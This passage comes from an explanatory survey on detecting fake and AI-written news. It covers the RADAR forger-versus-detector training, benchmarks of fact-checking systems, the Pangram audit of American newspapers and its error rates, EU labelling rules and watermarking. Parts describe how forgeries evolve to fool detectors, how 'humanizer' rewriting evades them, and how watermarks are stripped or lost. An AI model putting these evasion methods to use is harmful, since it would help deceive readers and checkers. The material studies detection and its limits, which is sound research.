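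The Snopes claims may be in the models' training data, a contamination problem that also affects older benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without any search, was nearly perfect on older Snopes claims but less accurate on claims from around the end of its training period or later. A model that has memorised Snopes's verdicts will easily catch an article that expands a rejected claim, but it may accept one that repeats a confirmed claim with a detail changed. Memorisation could therefore account for some of the difference between the categories.

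### The contest behind the categories

Wang, Koneru and colleagues took their categories from a contest at Pennsylvania State University in spring 2024, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* 110 students and staff used tools such as ChatGPT to produce 252 fake stories, competing for prizes of up to $500. They also had to explain how they made each story and why it was false. Nearly half of the stories expanded a false statement, and about one in nine distorted true facts. Many creators combined several methods, and some edited the model's text by hand.

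Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, half of them fake, without using the internet. They identified about 60% of the fakes, as did GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was 68% better than people at recognising the real stories. Even if GPT-4o recognised every real story, people must have recognised fewer than 60% of them, so they were at best slightly better than guessing on either kind.

Several features of the contest made the task hard for people. The organisers picked real stories that were unusual, so judges couldn't identify the fakes by their oddness. The judges knew that some stories were fake, which made them suspicious, and they wrongly called many real stories fake. They also couldn't look anything up. GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the real stories, since they came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and CNN, but that didn't help it with stories written for the contest.

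The human judges did better than GPT-4o on fakes about local news, getting 67% right against its 29%, probably because they knew the area. They did worse on the 13 text-only fakes that their creators had edited by hand, getting 38% right against GPT-4o's 77%.

GPT-4o did much better on the contest's fakes than on MANYFAKE. It caught 63% of the contest fakes made by direct instruction and 47% of those that distorted true facts, compared with 10% and less than 2% of the corresponding MANYFAKE articles. The two studies used different prompts, different writers and different versions of GPT-4o, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap. But the gap shows that detection rates for "subtle fakes" depend heavily on the set-up.

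### RADAR: training a detector against a forger

Text alone often can't reveal a changed detail, so an obvious remedy is to let the detector look up other reports. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, combined this with adversarial training, in which a forger and a detector improve in response to each other. Each of five rounds works as follows:

1. A small language model, the forger, rewrites 500 real articles so that some of their facts are wrong.
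2. For each article, the system retrieves the three most similar passages from an archive of about 811,000 news articles published in the same period.
3. The detector, a DeBERTa model, reads the article with these passages and estimates the probability that it is real.
4. The system finds the words that influenced the detector most, and a language model turns them into written criticism of the forgery.
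5. The detector trains on the 500 forgeries and 500 real articles, while the forger learns from the criticism and from its most successful forgeries.

The test set consists of the NBC News stories and the altered versions Chen and colleagues made of them. Ma and colleagues also tested on forgeries by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. They repeated the experiment with three different forgers, and the table gives the range of AUCs.

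| Detector | Original test set | Forgeries by GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Small prompted models, with retrieval | 0.56–0.68 | 0.52–0.60 |
| DeBERTa trained once on fixed forgeries, with retrieval | 0.64–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 |
| RADAR without retrieval | 0.60–0.68 | 0.60–0.61 |
| RADAR with retrieval | 0.74–0.76 | 0.69–0.70 |

An AUC of about 0.75 is useful for ranking articles for a human checker but far too low for flagging them automatically. Retrieval still added eight or nine points against the unfamiliar generator. The experiment used one dataset of news from March 2024, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs.

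The quality of the evidence probably matters more than the training method. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on the hardest forgeries when given passages from a news archive of the same size, and 0.86 when given Google results. The forgeries had evolved to deceive GPT-4o with that archive, which exaggerates the difference, but the other four models tested also did better with Google.

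Ma and colleagues also grouped their results by how much the wording of the retrieved passages overlapped with the article. Retrieval added 9 to 11 points when the overlap was moderate or high and nothing when it was low. The detector gained about as much from moderately similar passages as from near-copies, so it wasn't simply matching duplicates, though retrieval helped only when it found another report of roughly the same event.

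Related reports can also make a false detail more believable. Chen and colleagues' forger began one story by moving an Iranian parliamentary election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rejected it because Saudi Arabia doesn't elect a parliament. By the fifth round, the forger had moved the election back to Iran but given a false cause for the 2022 protests. The detector flagged discrepancies with other reports but still rated the story 9.2 out of 10 for plausibility. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's average rating of true stories from 7.8 to 9.3, but it also raised the ratings of forgeries.

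### Nine fact-checking systems on four datasets

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine systems on four datasets of claims to test how well evidence-based checking carries over from one subject to another. AVeriTeC contains claims from fact-checking sites, with evidence from the web. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts. ClimateCheck has social media claims about the climate to check against 394,269 scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims to check against Wikipedia. A system decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and two of the datasets add a label for conflicting evidence. The table gives macro F1 for five of the systems.

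| Method | Input | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies and logistic regression | Claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | Claim only | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | Claim and retrieved evidence | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | Claim and retrieved evidence | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
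| SANCTUARY | Claim and retrieved evidence | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

AIC CTU and SANCTUARY came first and second in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. SANCTUARY gave better verdicts on all four datasets, but AIC CTU did better on AVeriTeC by the competition's measure, which also scores the evidence. On ClimateCheck, a word-frequency classifier that saw no evidence beat both, partly by using shortcuts in the wording of the claims. The other systems also had poor evidence, because informal posts share few words with scientific abstracts and searches often returned irrelevant abstracts.

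Usmanova and colleagues separated finding evidence from judging it by giving two Llama models the evidence that human annotators had selected. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher than with retrieved evidence. They then gave the same claims to Claude Opus 4.8 under four conditions.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved once | 38.1% | 60.0% |
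| Retrieved again when the model asked for more | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Selected by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Retrieved evidence cut Claude's accuracy on AVeriTeC by more than half. The samples are small, but a fall of 43 points is too large to be noise. The bad evidence didn't necessarily make Claude believe falsehoods. The search used simple word matching, which had found only about 13% of the relevant evidence in the main experiment. The instructions published for the Llama models define "not enough information" as meaning that the supplied evidence doesn't settle the claim. If Claude had similar instructions, it may often have given that answer correctly because the evidence was useless, and the scoring would have counted it as an error.

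The 81% without evidence is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have been trained on the published fact-checks behind these claims. It couldn't have been trained on fact-checks of claims made after its training ended.

Web search doesn't always find useful evidence, even when it exists. DeVerna and Yan found that searching brought only moderate gains on PolitiFact claims, although PolitiFact's verdicts are online. When they supplied PolitiFact's own summaries, macro F1 rose by 233% on average. This is useful for a platform that wants to recognise old rumours when they return, but no such summary exists for a new claim.

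### Why retrieval is weakest for breaking news

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly evidence appears. They collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them. Human annotators checked each claim and decided whether the evidence available at each of three points in time was enough for a verdict.

| Evidence published up to | Claims that could be judged | Claims that could not |
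|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 694 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 2,794 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 2,903 | 1,489 |

Most of the useful evidence appeared by the end of the first day, but these were trending international stories that many outlets covered at once. The claims were also drawn from the headlines and the collected evidence, so they mostly concern things that somebody had reported. A rumour about one town's water supply may get no other coverage for a week. Even for the largest stories, a false report can spread unchecked in the early hours of the first day.

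The same benchmark tested whether models answer "ambiguous" when they lack evidence. With only the earliest material, always answering "ambiguous" would have been right 84% of the time, and none of the 18 models did better. GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and GPT-5.1 68%. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24% of the time because it kept giving firm verdicts. A model's accuracy when more evidence is available is a poor guide to how well it handles missing evidence. Three days after the events, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2.

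Systems that can return "not enough information" leave many articles undecided. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three evidence-based fact-checkers on news from June 2024 to September 2025. They returned that verdict for 33% to 50% of the items, sometimes because the search found nothing relevant and sometimes because the sources conflicted. For a story about mutilated camels used for begging in Chinese cities, one source confirmed the practice and another explained that people often mistake a kneeling camel for a disabled one.

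A lack of corroboration is also poor evidence of falsehood, because a newspaper's exclusive and a hoax site's invention may both be the only report of an event on the day they appear. A detector that treats uncorroborated stories as false will wrongly flag the exclusive, but accepting them would let the hoax through.

Wei and colleagues tried to avoid undecided cases with a system that starts with retrieved evidence. If an evaluating model rates the evidence insufficient, the system uses the language model's own reasoning, and if that also seems unreliable, it classifies the article by its emotional tone and style. It therefore relies on style for the newest and least documented stories, where it is most likely to miss a calmly written falsehood.

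## An audit of American newspapers: an authorship detector applied to published news

Researchers can count a detector's errors on a benchmark because they know the right answers, but nobody outside the newsroom knows which published articles a language model helped to write. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated how many there are by running 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a commercial authorship detector, which flagged about 9% of them.

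Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pangram, including its co-founder Bradley Emi, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits if AI use looks common and its product looks accurate. Tests of Pangram by outsiders are therefore stronger evidence here than the company's own.

### Where the flagged articles appeared

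Russell and colleagues started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, an automatically updated list of a site's latest articles. They downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper about twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles "AI-generated" and 3.9% "mixed". Both labels count as flags in the table.

| Articles | Share flagged |
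|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post* | 0.71% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.56% |

The contrast between large and small papers is weaker than it looks. Circulation figures, mostly from 2019, were available for only about half of the articles, which came from 24 large papers and 750 smaller ones. Pangram flagged 2.9% of articles at the median smaller paper and 1.8% at the median large one, and a rank-based test found no significant difference. A minority of smaller papers with very high rates raises the average for that group. Ownership seems to matter more. The share of flagged articles ranged from under 1% at Hearst's papers to 20.9% at Boone Newsmedia's.

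Subjects differed too. The rate was highest for weather (27.7%) and for science and technology (16.1%), and lowest for war and conflict (4.3%).

Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, made up 5% of the collection but about a sixth of the flags. Machine translation might explain this, if newspapers translate human-written English articles and Pangram flags the translations. To test this, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram flagged the Spanish versions of only four of the 100 articles labelled human, and it cleared the Spanish versions of 32 of the 200 flagged articles. Translation by GPT-4.1 could therefore account for only a small part of the 31%, though other translation software might give different results.

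In the three national papers, the flagged share of opinion pieces rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the flagged pieces were by guest writers, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists had rates below 0.5%.

Newspapers still appear to use much less AI than the rest of the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the company Graphite, which ran 55,400 English-language web articles through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. It found that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues' estimate was much lower, at 24%, partly because they counted web pages of every kind, whereas Graphite counted only articles and lists with a publication date.

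### How Pangram is trained, and what "mixed" means

Pangram is a classifier built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, describes how the company trains it:

1. The detector learns from many kinds of writing, including reviews, encyclopedia entries, fiction and scientific papers.
2. The company searches very large text collections for human writing that the detector mistakes for machine text. This is called hard-negative mining.
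3. A language model writes a similar text to go with each of these, known as a synthetic mirror, and the detector trains on both.
4. During training, an error on a human text costs the detector much more than an error on a machine text.
5. The company sets the threshold for a flag using millions of test documents.

The mirrors help keep the detector from learning shortcuts. If a human report on a bridge vote is paired with a machine-written one on the same vote, the detector can't use the subject to tell them apart. It can still learn other shortcuts. An early version of Pangram did well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. It had learned to treat oddly formatted pronunciation guides as a sign of a human author, because one dataset had garbled them.

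GPTZero, its main competitor in these tests, classifies a document sentence by sentence, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, says it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text.

Pangram divides a long article into segments and scores each one. "Mixed" should mean that some segments look human-written and others look machine-written. But Russell and colleagues also put articles that Pangram labelled "possibly AI" or "likely AI" in this category, so some articles may count as "mixed" only because their classification was uncertain.

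A correct "mixed" label doesn't show how the model was used. A reporter may have written a draft and had a model polish three paragraphs, or had a model write the whole story and then rewritten half of it. The machine-written text may also come from someone the reporter quoted. Pangram flagged a quotation in 3.4% of the articles that contained at least one long quotation and that it otherwise labelled human. One flagged quotation was a statement about a grant for planting trees at schools, and a model had probably written it before it reached the reporter.

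The "AI-generated" label is also ambiguous because light AI editing can trigger a flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% after a language model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. The rates may differ for news articles, which are longer than abstracts, but a person could still have done the reporting and most of the writing for a flagged article.

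### How often Pangram flags human writing

Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.001% for news, or one human-written article in 100,000. Emi reports higher rates for some other kinds of text, such as 0.23% for recipes, and advises against screening very short or formulaic writing. The company measures these rates mainly on held-out parts of large public datasets. The Wikipedia episode showed that this kind of test can fail to reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut.

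Russell and colleagues also cite a false-positive rate of 0.08% from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas, two economists who declare no conflict of interest. Their test included only 300 human news articles, and 0.08% of 300 is about a quarter of an article, so the figure is probably an average over four comparisons, one for each generator, with one mistake in total. They also chose the threshold that worked best on the same texts. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram made no errors on their 1,992 human texts, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

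Other outside tests also found a low false-positive rate. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages of blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none in 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. GPTZero made no errors on these texts either. Both samples are too small to distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.1%.

The newspaper audit counts "mixed" labels as AI use, which probably raises its false-positive rate. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly labelled at least one essay "AI" for about 0.3% of applicants, most of whom had submitted five. The error rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use.

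The most relevant check therefore comes from the audit itself. Counting both labels, Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 opinion pieces that the three national papers published before December 2022, or 0.10% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.23%). However, these were long, carefully edited essays. A local paper also runs short notices and weather reports, which are closer to the formulaic text that Emi advises against screening. Weather reports make up less than 1% of the collection, so the total would hardly change even if every flag on them were wrong.

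A second check covered ten reporters who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT, but it flagged 40% of those from 2025. If the detector were flagging their natural style, it should have flagged the older articles too.

Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and the two agreed on 88.2%.

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
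|---|---|---|
| **Pangram: human (500)** | 490 | 10 |
| **Pangram: AI-generated (500)** | 108 | 392 |

GPTZero's verdict matched Pangram's on 98% of the articles that Pangram labelled human (the paper's text gives 98.4%, which doesn't match its table) and on 78.4% of those it labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on AI-labelled articles to the detectors' different treatment of mixed text. That explains little, because they counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as agreement, and GPTZero still classified 108 of these articles as entirely human.

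GPTZero may have missed machine text that people had edited. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, it missed less than 2% of unedited machine-written news, but around half or more of most kinds of text that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. Under the least favourable assumption, in which GPTZero was right about all 108 and Pangram's "mixed" labels were wrong equally often, the flagged share would still fall only from 9.1% to 7.2%.

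### Why the total can be right and an accusation wrong

The false-positive rate also shows how many of the flags could be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human articles and flags a share q of all articles, then

share of flags that are wrong ≤ f / q

At a false positive rate of 0.08%, about 150 of the audit's 17,059 flags would be wrong, or less than 1%. The same rate would make up a much larger share of the flags where Pangram flags few articles, as it did for news in the three national papers.

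| False-positive rate | All articles (9.1% flagged) | National opinion pieces (4.56%) | National news (0.71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram's figure) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.08% (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.9% | 1.8% | 11% |
| 0.10% (older opinion pieces) | 1.1% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 0.23% (upper end of the interval) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 32% |

If the detector's false positive rate is 0.08%, about one in nine flags on national news could be wrong. At the upper end of the interval for that rate, nearly one in three could be. The estimate that about 9% of newspaper articles show signs of AI use holds at any of these rates, but a flag on a single news story in the *Washington Post* is much weaker evidence of AI use.

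The more articles a reporter publishes, the more likely the detector is to wrongly flag at least one. With a false-positive rate of 0.10% and independent errors, a reporter who publishes 200 articles a year without using AI would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag that year. The audit covered 34,608 writers, so it almost certainly flagged some who never used AI.

Many flags on the same writer are stronger evidence than a single flag. Pangram flagged 519 of the 576 articles that one of the ten reporters published in 2025, whereas random errors would have produced about one flag. But errors can cluster, because a detector that mistakes a writer's habit for a sign of AI will do so repeatedly. The reporter's unflagged articles from before ChatGPT are therefore more informative than the number of flags.

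Any machine-assisted articles that Pangram missed would lower the audit's estimate of 9%. Epoch AI had three models imitate particular authors after reading five passages by each, and Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, including 25% of the scientific ones. Detectors trained on older models can also miss text from newer ones. If Pangram caught only 90% of the machine-assisted articles in the audit, the true share would be about 10%. Nobody knows what proportion it catches when reporters have edited the text, so 9% is more likely to be too low than too high.

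The estimate also applies only to summer 2025. AI News Audit (2025), the project's website, has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram.

### Factual errors in the flagged articles

Russell and colleagues checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They looked for hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. Of the articles labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one hallucination, compared with five of those labelled human, a ratio of 8.2. The ratio is imprecise because so few articles in the human group contained any (the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 20), but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

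The mistakes included invented quotations and wrong statistics. An article in the *Los Angeles Sentinel* put the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, at 52% instead of 19%. An article in the *Advocate-Messenger* about the paper's own history gave its print schedule as five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

The language models may not have caused all of the extra errors. Russell and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups by newspaper or subject, and a newspaper with two reporters and no copy editor may be more likely both to use a model and to publish mistakes. The researchers also don't mention hiding Pangram's labels from the people who checked the articles, who may have looked harder for errors in the AI-generated group.

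Machine authorship would also be a poor substitute for a veracity detector. Leaving out the "mixed" articles, which nobody checked, the two error rates imply about 4,000 AI-generated articles with an unsupported claim in the whole collection, and about 8,500 human ones. An editor who treated Pangram's "AI-generated" label as a warning of falsehood would get these results:

- Recall would be about 32%, because two-thirds of the articles with errors came from people.
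- Precision would be 41%, because the checkers found no error in 59 of the 100 AI-generated articles.

The recall figure is rough because it depends on five human articles. The true value could be anywhere from under a fifth to about half. The label could still help an editor decide what to check first, because a flagged article is much more likely to contain a mistake. But most of these are mixed-truth articles, and the label doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

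### Few newspapers told their readers

Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. An earlier version of the study found five disclosures in 100 articles, according to Maryland Today.

The researchers also looked for each newspaper's policy on AI. Twelve papers had public policies that allowed its use, and two, the *New York Post* and the student-run *Michigan Daily*, had policies that prohibited it. The researchers found no policy for the other 186. None of the ten reporters in the smaller study disclosed any AI use, and none of those the researchers contacted replied.

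Some of these omissions are more serious than others. One newspaper in the collection, the *Argonaut*, appeared to be entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters. At the other extreme, a reporter may have used a model only to tidy a few sentences, which many editors wouldn't expect anyone to disclose. Pangram's labels don't distinguish these cases reliably, so the audit can't be used to determine how many of the 193 articles should have carried a notice.

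Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers publish rules on which uses of AI must be disclosed, and that reporters keep a record of how they used it. They also recommend asking outside contributors to declare any AI use when they submit an article. A signed declaration would give an editor something to check that doesn't depend on a detector.

### The European Union's labelling rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text on matters of public interest to say so. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to emailexpert.

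The rule has a large exception. The compliance company Dastra explains that publishers don't have to disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that media companies that sign a voluntary code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception.

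If the same rule had applied to the newspapers in the audit, many of the 193 undisclosed articles might have been legal, because a paper would not have to tell readers that a report was machine-written if an editor had read it before publication. The rule is aimed more at sites like the content farms that NewsGuard lists.

The European Commission (2026) approved draft guidelines on these duties in July, with formal adoption to follow once all the translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding and, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, exempt routine corrections of spelling and grammar.

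A detector would be of limited use in enforcing this rule. A regulator would need to know whether a model generated or altered the text, whether the change went beyond routine correction, and whether anyone reviewed the result. A flag from Pangram is good evidence only on the first point. Factual errors might suggest nobody reviewed an article carefully, but human editors miss errors too. The publisher's records would be much better evidence.

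### Could marking at the source replace detection?

Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Another firm, Slaughter and May, writes that marking and disclosure together should "in theory" help people understand which content AI has generated or altered.

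One way to mark text is with a statistical watermark. Suppose a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half at each word, and the generator slightly favours one half. In a human text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured half by chance. If 140 did, the text would almost certainly carry the watermark, since the chance of that many in human writing is less than one in ten million. Unlike Pangram, this test doesn't depend on a sample of human writing, so whoever runs it can calculate the false-positive rate in advance.

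Checking for a watermark cannot identify AI-written text that has none. Puccetti and colleagues showed that a content farm can cheaply adapt a freely downloadable model, and the farm can then leave the watermark out. Rewording or translating a marked text changes the words that carry the signal, and a mark stored in a file's metadata can disappear when someone copies the text into another program. Short texts may contain too few words for a reliable test.

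Marking would therefore work best for publishers who use well-known AI services and have no reason to hide that they do. For them, a watermark could provide much firmer evidence than a detector's estimate, although it couldn't show whether an editor had checked the facts. An unmarked article could have been written by a person, or by a model that added no mark or whose mark was later lost, so anyone investigating it would still need a detector or the writer's notes and drafts.

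## What wrong flags and missed fakes cost writers, publishers and readers

A writer whom a detector has wrongly flagged may have only notes and drafts to prove that a person wrote the text. Wrong flags can also hurt the outlet that publishes an accurate story and the readers who stop believing it. Missed fakes produce fewer complaints, since the people they mislead usually don't know it.

### Writers who had to defend their own work

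Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, described one such case in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detection tools had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. The client paid for the samples but hired another writer for the full book proposal. The client told NPR that she had screened McGraw's work but chose based on experience and fit. McGraw believes the flags cost her the job. Because a client can have several reasons for turning a writer down, the writer can't tell how much a flag mattered.

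Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, replied that his company's detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. The article doesn't name the tools that flagged McGraw, so it is unclear whether Pangram was one of them. The article cites a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 machine-written papers that a person had reworded. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how often a detector would flag someone in McGraw's position.

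Detectors that rely on perplexity are more likely to wrongly flag published work, because language models predict text from their own training data unusually well, according to Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. This could explain why a detector labelled a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. An editor who runs such a detector on a reporter's old articles may get false alarms that the reporter's unpublished drafts would not trigger.

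The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, had to stop accepting submissions for a time. Clarke doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He wants editors who suspect a submission is AI-written to reject it without accusing the writer.

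If people had written all 1,100 of the month's submissions, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 11 of them, and one with a rate of 0.1% would flag about one. Clarke's rule would spare these writers a charge of dishonesty. But a writer who gets an ordinary rejection never hears about the flag and so can't send the editor earlier drafts, and the editor never learns that the detector was wrong. An editor who privately asked for notes or a document's version history could correct the mistake.

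The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warned in May that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". It said that an author can lose a publishing contract and their reputation over a false positive. Fear of being wrongly flagged can also change how people write. McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dash she learned to use in journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to look more human. These changes may not help much, because detectors weigh patterns across a whole text.

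### Second-language writers and entertainment reporters

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang and colleagues (2023), is the best-known evidence that wrong flags affect some writers more than others. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many second-language writers use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

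Those detectors are old, and the 61% can't be applied to newer classifiers. But a low overall error rate doesn't prove that a detector is free of the bias, because second-language writers may have written only a small share of the texts it was tested on.

Veracity detectors have weaknesses too. Lai found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to flag true entertainment stories as fake. Such errors can affect important stories, because entertainment outlets sometimes break them. The celebrity news site TMZ, for example, reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

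Lai's figures also show why agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. Of 1,421 true entertainment stories, DeepSeek called 249 fake and GPT-5.2 called 297 fake. If their errors were independent, both would have called about 52 of the same stories fake, but the actual number was 135. Anyone who rejected a story only when both models called it fake would still have rejected 9.5% of the true stories. The same problem may have affected McGraw, whose client relied on several authorship detectors.

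### How a fair-looking rule can penalise small publishers

The damage a wrong flag does to a publisher depends on how the platform acts on it. News loses its value quickly, so a three-day appeal may restore a story after most readers have lost interest. A national newspaper can probably reach someone at the platform sooner than a site with two reporters.

Small publishers are also more likely to be penalised by chance, even when the detector's error rate is the same for every outlet. Suppose a platform demotes any outlet if its detector flags more than 3% of the outlet's articles in a month, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of accurate articles at random. A local site that publishes 150 accurate articles a month would average three flags, but would get five or more, enough for demotion, in about 18% of months. A large newspaper with 6,000 accurate articles would average 120 flags and almost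 never reach the 181 needed for demotion.

In practice, error rates also differ between outlets, as Bozarth and Budak found for small and right-leaning ones. A platform could reduce the effect of chance by checking a minimum number of an outlet's flagged articles before acting, but this would not remove a bias in the detector.

### When a wrong verdict reaches a reader

Readers may see a detector's verdict beside the news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that measured the effect on 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, 20 true and 20 false. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

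A control group saw only the headlines. Another group also saw an assessment of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, and a further group could click a button to see it. ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. The table compares the people who always saw its assessments with the control group, in percentage points.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
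|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True, judged false | 4 | −12.8 | Not significant |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False, judged false | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

The trial mainly measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. ChatGPT's assessments lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Weighted by the number of headlines, the two significant changes in belief account for about 3.5 of those points. ChatGPT's 18 correct rejections did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines, so they did little to offset the harm.

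The rise in belief when ChatGPT was unsure suggests that systems that answer "not enough information" could also make false headlines more believable. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with a phrase such as "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support. However, the result is based on only two false headlines. An uncertain verdict may still be useful to an editor who then looks for evidence, even if it misleads readers who don't check further.

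Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points, mainly because readers believed more of the true headlines. This doesn't show that readers trust people more than machines, because the human fact-checks were always correct, opened with a plain "true" or "false", and described the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected this group's answers a year after the other groups'. A system that gave equally clear and accurate verdicts might have done as well.

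Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments opened slightly more than half of them. When ChatGPT had correctly labelled a headline false, those who opened the assessment were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The assessment probably didn't cause this, because people may have opened it for headlines they already found believable. Still, many kept their opinion after reading a correct assessment, so an optional fact-check button may achieve little.

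ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. People's tendency to follow wrong verdicts will probably change more slowly. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, in which readers relied on warning labels when deciding which news to trust, even if the labels were wrong. The researchers attribute this to readers' experience with labels that people write and mostly get right. If so, readers might for a while give an automated system the trust that human fact-checkers earned, and its mistakes could damage that trust.

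Readers can take a warning seriously even when a machine produced it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings (from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform) on false information with no warning. All four reduced trust, but AI warnings were slightly more effective overall, and their effect did not depend significantly on how much people trusted news organisations. This influence makes a detector's correct flags more useful but also increases the harm its wrong flags do.

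### An "AI-generated" label on a true story

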